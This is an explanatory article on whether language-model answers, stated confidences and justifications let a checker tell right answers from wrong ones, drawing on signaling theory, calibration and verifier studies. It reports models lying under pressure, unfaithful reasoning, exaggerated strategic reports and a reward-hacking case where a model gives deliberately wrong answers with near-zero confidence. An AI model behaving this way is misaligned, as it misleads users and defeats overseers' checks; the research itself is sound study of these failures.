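# Whether a language model's answers can show a checker that they are correct

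## What does it mean for an answer to signal that it is correct?

People use large language models to answer questions in mathematics, medicine, law and software engineering. Some of the answers are wrong, and wrong answers often read as fluently as right ones. Deciding whether to accept an answer is easy when checking it takes less work than producing it. The blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out that a reader can run a piece of code, or click on a web address to see whether it exists. A translation is harder to check, and so is a single number pulled from a million documents, because checking either one takes nearly as much work as redoing the task. In these cases, the reader would like the text of the answer itself to give some sign of whether it is correct.

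A *generator*, the language model, receives a question and produces a *message*, which consists of the answer, any reasoning shown with it and any stated confidence. The *checker*, who may be a person, another model or the same model asked again, sees only this message and has not been told whether the answer is right. After reading the message, the checker accepts or rejects the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) represents this setup as a question, a justification, an answer, a correctness variable that equals 1 when the answer is right, and a rater who returns a 1 or a 0. The justification does not include private reasoning that the model keeps from the user. Other papers call the generator a prover, sender or solver, and the checker a verifier, receiver or judge.

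Economists have studied the same arrangement since the 1970s. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys economic models in which an informed sender has a private "type" and sends a signal, and an uninformed receiver acts on it. If every type sends a different signal (*separating*), the receiver can work out the type. If all types send the same signal (*pooling*), the receiver learns nothing about the type. For a language model, the two types are having a right answer and having a wrong one. The sender in Sobel's survey knows its type, but a language model may have no information about whether its answer is right.

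### Likelihood ratios, and one worked example

Most real messages fall somewhere between separating and pooling, so a measure of degree is more useful than the two extremes. The *likelihood ratio* of a message m is

LR(m) = P(m given that the answer is right) / P(m given that the answer is wrong).

A ratio of 1 means that the message is equally common with right and wrong answers and carries no information about which one this is. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the answer, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form if one works with odds, that is, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

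odds after the message = odds before the message × LR(m).

Doctors use the same arithmetic for diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.3. For an 80-year-old man with a prior risk of 80%, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 4 to 41.2, a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old with a prior risk of 0.5%, the same result leaves the probability below 5%.

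A checker's verdict has a likelihood ratio too. For acceptance, it is the share of right answers the checker accepts (the true positive rate) divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false positive rate). Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is right 80% of the time, giving 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. A lenient checker and a strict checker both accept 95% of the right answers, but the lenient one accepts 60% of the wrong answers and the strict one accepts only 10%.

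| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | LR of acceptance | Share right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 800 | 200 | 1 | 80% |
| Lenient | 760 | 120 | 1.58 | 86% |
| Strict | 760 | 20 | 9.5 | 97% |

The lenient checker rejects 120 answers, and the share of correct answers among those it accepts is six percentage points higher than the model's accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the *verifier gain*. It is also the most that a user could improve accuracy by asking the model repeatedly until the checker accepts an answer. The strict checker's gain is 17 points.

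The model's accuracy sets the odds that an answer is right before the checker looks at it, and the likelihood ratio sets how much the message changes those odds. The two can vary independently. Suppose a weaker model is right only half the time, but the strict checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Acceptance then raises the odds from 1 to 9.5, so about 90% of the accepted answers are right. This is a higher share than the lenient checker achieves with the model that is right 80% of the time.

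A checker can score well without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues note that a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without reading any of them. Their measure of how well justifications help a rater therefore gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones. By that measure, training that raised one small model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic by 56 percentage points barely changed how well raters could judge its answers. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to rank among the lowest on this measure. This may be partly a selection effect, since the mistakes a strong model still makes tend to be on hard questions. Even so, a buyer who looks only at a model's accuracy will not learn how easy its errors are to catch.

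Some real checkers are lenient. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the published verdicts of eight language models acting as judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.84. For the model in the example, that would raise the share of right answers from 80% overall to 88% among accepted answers. The judges' errors were not independent, since a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the errors had been independent, each further acceptance would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about the same factor again. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which lowered the ratio slightly to 1.79. Voting did improve results on GPQA, a set of science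 questions. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and the rates for current models may well differ.

### Completeness, soundness and AUROC

The two error rates correspond to two older ideas from the theory of proofs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked how an all-powerful prover could convince a verifier with limited computing time. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) restates their definition, which has two requirements. *Completeness* requires that if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1. *Soundness* requires that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability close to 1, whatever the prover does.

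Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied completeness and soundness to language models. Their version of completeness also requires the generator to get every problem right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this makes accuracy part of the definition of checkability, even though a model can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. Their version is more useful here. It requires the checker to accept right answers that the generator presents properly, and to reject wrong answers however the generator presents them.

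Soundness is much stronger than a low false positive rate because it covers every possible wrong answer. A false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that one particular generator wrote, and another generator may write more convincing ones. Iyengar gives an example from HumanEval, a set of programming problems with a fixed suite of tests. The same tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Since nobody can try every possible wrong answer, Kirchner and colleagues use a relaxed form of soundness, which requires a low false positive rate against a limited set of deliberate attacks.

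Checkers can also fail by rejecting correct answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs that check the work of software agents. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one class of tasks, the programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted no attacks but only 23% of the valid solutions. An acceptance from such a checker is strong evidence that a solution is valid, but a rejection is weak evidence that it is invalid, and most valid solutions are lost. Whether this loss matters depends on how many attempts there are. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, filtering a single attempt through a model judge cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt.

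Some checkers return a score instead of a verdict, and some generators state a confidence. These are usually summarized by the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. If the verdicts in the worked example are treated as scores of 1 and 0, the lenient checker has an AUROC of 0.675 and the strict one 0.925.

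The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even though its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high. An AUROC pooled over many questions can also overstate how well a checker compares answers to the same question, because some of the ranking may come from telling easy questions apart from hard ones. On the software repairs, Iyengar found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, but 0.75 when comparing attempts at the same task. The lower number is more relevant to a user who has one question and several candidate answers.

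### A signal is relative to a checker

These quantities depend on the reader as well as the message. If a reader cannot see the subtle gap in a flawed proof, it looks the same to them as a sound proof, and the likelihood ratio for that reader is 1. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports a case of this in experiments where one language model argues for an answer and another questions it before accepting or rejecting the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed and the verdicts fell to near chance. The paper's explanation is that the checking model lacked the knowledge to tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

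Whether an answer signals that it is correct depends on the checker's effort as well as its knowledge. Zhu and colleagues showed three language models 40 answers to competition problems, without any reasoning. The models gave the correct verdict 55% of the time when they judged at once and 85% of the time when they could reason first. The increase is partly due to how the researchers picked the items, which they chose so that instant verdicts would fail on half of them. But the answers were the same in both conditions, and they became informative only once the checkers reasoned about the problems.

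The claim that a model's answers are checkable is incomplete unless it specifies what the checker knows, how much time the checker has, and what kind of question the model is answering.

### Correctness, honesty and faithfulness

Correctness, honesty and faithfulness are easy to confuse. An answer is *correct* if it is true. The generator is *honest* if it says what it believes. The reasoning shown is *faithful* if it is the reasoning the model actually used.

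The number 91 is not prime, since 7 × 13 = 91. A model that believes 91 is prime and says so is honest but wrong. A model that knows 91 is not prime, but agrees with a user who insists that it is, is dishonest. If a model remembers from its training data that 91 is not prime, and then writes out a trial division that played no part in its answer, it is correct and honest about the number, but its written reasoning is unfaithful.

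In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They gave a model a reason to say something false about a fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as the model's belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is out of date, but the distinction between honesty and accuracy still applies. The method works only if researchers can find out what a model believes, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no operational definition where they cannot.

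Faithfulness is about how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. Under the definition in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), even a flawed chain of steps is faithful if the model did reason that way. Written reasoning can also contain everything needed to reach the answer without having produced it, so *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the question influence the answer only through that reasoning.

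A checker does not always need faithfulness to know whether an answer is right. For example, a checker can multiply 7 by 13 and get 91 whether or not the model did the division. *Legibility*, as Kirchner and colleagues use the term, likewise lets a checker verify a solution while ignoring how the generator found it. Faithfulness matters more when the checker cannot test the steps and relies on the process that produced them.

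*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge and self-expression, and self-expression alone is not enough to produce a signal. Suppose that whatever a model can detect about its own reliability looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong. Then any rule for turning that inner state into a statement of confidence makes each statement equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The model can be sincere when it says it is sure, but the checker learns nothing from this because the model is just as sure when it is wrong. An honest model can pass on only what it has some access to, though the checker may do better by other means, such as comparing the answer with facts the model never had.

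### Three kinds of message

The reason a message might be more common with right answers than with wrong ones depends on the kind of message. A *bare claim*, such as "I am certain that 91 is composite", takes no effort to make and contains nothing to test; economists call it cheap talk. A *checkable message* contains evidence that the checker can test and that is hard or impossible to produce for a wrong answer, such as the factors 7 and 13 in this case. A *costly message* is informative because the sender gives up more by sending it when the answer is wrong, just as a warranty costs a firm more when its products break.

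## Does a model's bare claim to be right carry information?

A language model can write "I am certain" in the same few tokens whether its answer is right or wrong. Economists have worked out when a message that takes no effort to send can inform its reader, and in the simplest case it never can.

Suppose the generator gains whenever the checker accepts, whether or not the answer is right, and the checker cannot test the answer. Let a(m) be the probability that the checker accepts after reading message m. If a("I am certain") were higher than a("I think so"), the generator would do better by writing "I am certain" whether its answer was right or wrong, so it would never write "I think so". Every message that stays in use must therefore have the same chance of acceptance. If the checker is more likely to accept whenever a message makes a right answer more probable, then no message in use can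 change that probability, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

This argument is about *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, such that neither could do better by changing only its own. Sobel gives the general result that cheap talk cannot change what the receiver does in equilibrium when every type of sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same order.

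Whether a bare claim carries information depends on what the sender wants. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm, Rayco, which does not. Rayco has a demanding job that suits high ability and an undemanding one that suits low ability. In the first version, Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, so Rayco can believe what she says about her ability, since a lie would hurt her too. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. Her claim to high ability then carries no information, because she would make it in either case.

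Farrell and Rabin call a type *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe she is that type exactly when she is. If a generator loses as much as the user does from a wrong answer, it gains nothing by claiming certainty falsely, so its "I am certain" can be informative. The same claim carries no information if the generator gains from any acceptance, because it then benefits from being believed even when it is wrong.

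Even the first Sally might fail to inform Rayco. If Rayco ignores everything she says, she may as well talk at random, and then Rayco is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it implausible between people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the literal meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. For a language model, the answer depends mostly on how its developers trained it.

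### Partly opposed interests

In 1982, Crawford and Sobel analysed the large middle ground between Sally's two cases. In the standard version of their model, the sender sees a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver does not. For example, ω could be the reliability of a piece of advice. After reading the sender's message, the receiver picks an action a and loses (a − ω)², so the receiver wants a to equal ω. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so the sender wants a to exceed ω by a fixed bias b.

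Exact reports cannot be credible in this game. With a bias of 0.1, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6 if the receiver took reports at face value. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.1, the sender would report 0.7, and so on. Vaguer messages can be credible. When the sender can only say "low" or "high", saying "high" for a low value may raise the receiver's estimate by more than the sender wants.

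Let "low" cover values from 0 to a cut t, and "high" cover the rest. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A sender who sees exactly t has to be indifferent between the two messages, so the action this sender would like best, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

The receiver then chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. That is 0.15 from the receiver's choice after "low" and 0.35 from the choice after "high", so this sender truthfully says "low".

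No finer language is possible at this bias. In general, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 for any positive ℓ. The two-word language still cuts the receiver's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. More intervals fit as the bias shrinks, and at 0.01 seven fit. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals do not fit, so only babbling is possible.

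A generator with a mild incentive to look reliable could therefore still give a checker credible labels such as "probably right" or "probably wrong". A stated confidence of 87% would deserve less trust than the rough category it falls in.

### How well the theory fits language models

The theory describes a sender who chooses a message by considering how the receiver will respond, but a language model's messages come from its training. The model first learns to imitate human writing, in which "I am certain" presumably accompanies true statements somewhat more often than "I think so" does. Developers then adjust the model using rewards based on human ratings or answer keys. This process isn't guaranteed to produce an equilibrium of any game.

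The pooling argument still shows which way a given reward pushes a model. If raters who cannot check answers score confident ones higher, training will favour confident wording whether the answer is right or wrong. How far a particular model has moved in that direction has to be measured.

People do not follow the theory closely either. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) reviews evidence from laboratory games that human senders tend to reveal more than equilibrium predicts, and that receivers sometimes trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives. In the paper's own experiment, pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. In one condition, the models could exchange a one-sentence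 message before each round, and the instructions said that messages were not binding and should be interpreted with caution. Messages that were mere babble should have made no difference, but in most combinations of model and setting, the messages made cooperation steadier from round to round. For Qwen 2.5 7B under neutral instructions, the typical deviation from a smooth trend fell from 0.37 to 0.06. So these models do react to non-binding messages, though steadier cooperation is little evidence of whether the messages were true.

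### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, with language models as the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each prompt gave the model the true state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. The study used five biases from 0 to 0.12, and 200 states for each combination of model, bias and instructions. The eight models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from an older tier, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from a newer one. With later extensions, the study collected 39,569 messages.

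To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 bins and calculated what fraction of the uncertainty about the right bin each message removed. A score of 1 means the message identifies the bin, and 0 means it reveals nothing about the bin.

| Bias | Score of the models' messages | Score in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
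| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The other models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as equilibrium allows. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they started out very informative and never came near the predicted level. Telling a model to maximize its own payoff, or that honesty was important, made almost no difference.

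The models scored high on this measure even though they mostly exaggerated, announcing the state plus their own bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages and the true states behind them, so it subtracted the exaggeration and recovered the state almost perfectly.

A reader who took the same number at face value would have done what the sender wanted. The prompts did not tell the models which sort of receiver they faced. A user who sees a single answer from an unfamiliar model has no record from which to work out the correction, so they are closer to the trusting reader than to the fitted receiver. Even the fitted receiver's success depended on how it read the messages. When the researchers replaced it with one that used only a general-purpose numerical summary of each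 message's meaning, which does not preserve the value of a written number, the same messages appeared to carry almost no information.

The models' openness also happened to benefit them. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.0144 if it reveals the state to the fitted receiver and 0.0496 if it plays the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about what the models would do in a setting that rewards vagueness.

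Some of the models could produce the strategic answer when told how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four older models did so in at most 0.5%. The formula is standard and probably appears in the training data, so the two newer models may have recalled the answer as much as calculated it. Either way, their behaviour can't be explained by an inability to produce the strategy.

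### Stated confidence

The models in that game could read the true state in the prompt. A model answering a medical question has no such number to pass on or exaggerate, but it may still have some indication of whether it is right. The usual way to measure this is to ask for a confidence along with the answer, often on a scale from 0 to 100. If the stated confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, its AUROC is above 0.5.

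Mason and Anand (2026), by contrast, found in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that four small open models tended to report more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. They asked the models, "How confident are you in this answer?" and found AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. An AUROC of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 72% of the time. Confidence was moderate on facts that the models got right and highest on plausible inventions, such as an account of a syndrome that does not exist.

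Two larger or more recent sets of results, however, suggest that a model's confidence can carry information about whether its answer is right. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and confidences from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found higher values on short trivia questions, 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5.

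| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | 4 open models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Facts mixed with invented people, events and citations | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Cacioli | 33 models from 8 families | 1,500 multiple-choice questions | 0.498 to 0.806 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 trivia questions | 0.956 and 0.937 |

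All of these numbers are rough estimates. The trivia result rests on nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other, so moving a single error up or down the ranking would change it noticeably. It also depended on careful marking, because the automatic marking had counted seven correct answers as wrong. In one case, a model wrote "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". When a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident.

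Mason and Anand's result has a different weakness. They quote the confidence question but don't give the answer scale, a table of results by model, or what the AUROC compares. For their other signals, they compared questions that have an answer with questions that don't. If they scored stated confidence the same way, a model that correctly and confidently replied "there was no such treaty" would count towards the inversion. Such replies were probably common. Without any checking, 75.8% of all responses were correct, and since only half of the questions had an answer, the models must have responded correctly to at least half of the others. The direction of the finding may well be the same under stricter scoring, but its size is uncertain.

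### Why the studies disagree

The questions are probably the most important difference. A multiple-choice test always offers a right option, and trivia questions are about things that exist. On such questions a model's errors tend to come from weak or conflicting memories, which may leave it less sure. Half of the questions in Mason and Anand's main set had no answer: 25 were about invented people or papers, 25 were about invented historical events, 25 asked for citations that do not exist, and 25 were about the future or private matters. A question about an invented study supplies a plausible premise, and a model that accepts the premise has nothing in memory to contradict it. The set also separated what is true from what sounds likely by including 20 true facts that sound false, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings.

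Mixing question types can push the overall AUROC below 0.5 even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well within one type. Suppose a model answers 100 ordinary questions, with confidence 80 in each of its 90 right answers and 60 in each of its 10 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1. If we add 20 questions about invented subjects, and the model makes up an answer to each with confidence 95, then each right answer outranks only 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The pooled AUROC is now 0.33, within the range that Mason and Anand report. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that this happened in their experiment, but it shows that both sets of findings could be true of the same model.

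An inverted signal still carries information, unlike a pooled one. A checker who knew that the AUROC was 0.3 could reverse the ranking and get 0.7. But in the example, reversing it would ruin a perfect ranking on the ordinary questions. To use the number, the checker needs to know roughly what kind of question the model is answering, which is hard when the subject of the question may not exist.

Subject matter also makes a difference within ordinary questions. Across Cacioli's 33 models, the average AUROC was 0.750 on applied and professional subjects, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than guessing, on natural science. Cacioli warns against relying on such profiles for single models, since most of them differed considerably between random halves of the questions. But the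 gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too large for chance alone to explain.

The models differ as well. Mason and Anand tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In Cacioli's data, the Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored only 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565, so some small models give nearly useless confidences even without invented subjects. Size is not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793, well above its GPT-5.4 at 0.649.

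Newer models often have a higher AUROC, which can rise because a model makes fewer confident errors or because it reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Gemma 3 27B gave 321 wrong answers with a confidence of 70 or more. Its successor, Gemma 4 31B, answered 83% of those questions correctly and was about as confident as Gemma 3 on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mostly because there were fewer confident errors. In contrast, on the errors that both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 made, average confidence fell from 89 to 81 with the newer model. Lower confidence on errors is more useful to a user who wants warnings about the errors that remain.

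The third source of disagreement is how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked about them again in equivalent words. One rewording asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they then subtracted from one. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8 because of the wording alone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one rewording and to 0.909 with the other.

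A larger change in format can matter much more. Twenty of Cacioli's models had also taken a separate test that asked them, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Their performance on that test had a rank correlation of zero with how well their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its numerical confidence reached an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests used different questions, so format is not the only possible cause. Software can also create a false difference. In the first version of the study, a program filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 replies by GPT-oss-120B in which it found no number, and the model's AUROC came out as 0.530. Without those values, it is 0.800.

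The three studies differ in their questions, models and wording, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible reason why wording has so much influence. In its experiments, a model answered a question and stated its confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Across four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. On this evidence, "I am 90% sure" partly reflects how committed the model is to its answer, which is related to whether the answer is right but is not the same thing.

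### Training that gives the claim a meaning

A confident claim takes no effort to write, but developers can make it informative by training the model with a suitable reward. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, however, commonly gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Saying "I don't know" then scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. The reward also ignores any confidence the model states with its guess, so training doesn't push that confidence to match how likely the guess is to be right.

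The remedy is to score the confidence as well. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so the best report is the true probability. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the scores are as follows.

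| Reported confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Squaring the distance between the report and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, then for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1. A model trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

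A model's stated confidence can be accurate on average and still carry no information about which answers are right. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer is well calibrated, because its confidence matches how often it is right. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Its expected loss under the Brier score is 0.24. If the model could tell that half of its answers had a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance, it would still be right 60% of the time, but reporting those two numbers would reduce its expected loss to 0.15. The Brier score therefore rewards a model for using whatever it can detect about its own reliability.

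Used alone, the Brier score has an obvious loophole. A model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state zero confidence and suffer no loss at all. Damani and colleagues, who introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), avoid this by adding the two rewards together: 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score. A right answer with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². The expected reward works out as

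p² − (q − p)².

The best report is again q = p, which gives the model an average score of p². This score grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, an accurate report scores 0.36 on average, a claim of certainty scores 0.20, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The model will still guess when it knows little, since even a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, but it does best to report its low confidence in the guess.

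Other proper scoring rules do not combine as well with the correctness reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes the importance of the Brier score staying between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a report by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, has no upper limit. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, even the best report has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.67, more than the 0.6 the model expects to earn for correctness. The model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report a 0% chance that it is right.

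The loophole shows up in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards for Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on questions adapted from the HotpotQA collection. Under the reward labelled "Brier Score", accuracy on one part of the test fell to zero, and the Brier loss fell almost to zero. The model had apparently learned to give wrong answers and assign them almost no confidence. Among the variants that avoided this collapse, one reached an accuracy of 63% with an AUROC of 0.64, and another reached 53% with an AUROC of 0.77. Training can make a model's confidence more informative while making its answers less accurate, so a comparison of training methods needs both figures. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a confidence about the reasoning to the confidence about the answer, and aims to improve calibration without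 a substantial loss of accuracy.

Scoring rules move the generator from the second Sally's position to the first's, because an unjustified "I am certain" lowers the reward during training. Scoring requires an answer key. When people use the model, there is no key and no penalty, so its claim to be right is informative only to the extent that habits from training carry over. A model that learned from questions with real answers may not have learned to doubt a question about an invented treaty. Later training could also undo the effect if it rewards approval from raters who prefer confident answers and cannot check them.

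A checker can get around some of this by keeping a record, as the fitted receiver in the Crawford–Sobel experiment did. If the checker knows how often a model was right when its answers were marked "90% sure", it can interpret that number whatever the model's developers intended by it. Given the results on wording and question type, though, the record applies only to the same model, asked in the same way, about the same kind of question.

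## Does the reasoning a model gives help a checker tell right answers from wrong ones?

A language model usually gives a justification with its answer, such as a derivation or some supporting facts, which the checker can examine. The checker may find an arithmetic error in one of the steps and reject the answer. But a justification can also lead a checker to accept a wrong answer that looked doubtful on its own. To find out which effect is larger, researchers compare checkers who see the justification with checkers who see only the answer.

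### Measuring whether a justification helps

Zhu and colleagues use the term *error verifiability* for how well a justification lets a checker judge whether an answer is correct. They collect two verdicts on each answer, the first from a checker who sees only the question and the answer, and the second from a checker who also sees the justification. They sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was right. The score is the accuracy of the second verdict, averaged over the four cells with equal weight:

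v = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) / 4.

The table shows what two unhelpful checkers would score.

| Cell | Answer | First verdict, from the answer alone | Accuracy if the checker accepts everything | Accuracy if the checker repeats the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | Reject | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Right | Reject | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Right | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

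A checker who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the generator is. So does a checker who ignores the justification and repeats the first verdict. To score higher, a checker has to change more first verdicts from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

The equal weights have a drawback. If a generator makes only four mistakes in 200 answers, those four mistakes decide half of its score.

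### What checkers do with a justification

Zhu and colleagues gave people the same 40 competition answers as their model checkers. Nineteen university students, who had all passed a test of mathematics and reading, each judged eight answers with a justification and eight without. They had three to four minutes for each answer and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. The table compares the students with the three models, which judged either immediately or after reasoning.

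| Checker | Accuracy from the answer alone | Accuracy with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.836 | 0.809 |
| Models, judging at once | 0.550 | 0.848 |
| Models, reasoning first | 0.850 | 0.908 |

The students did slightly worse with the justification, but they gave only about 140 verdicts in each condition. The difference is about four verdicts and could easily be chance. The models that judged immediately improved by 30 points, though much of that gain could be because the items were deliberately chosen to be ones that instant verdicts often got wrong.

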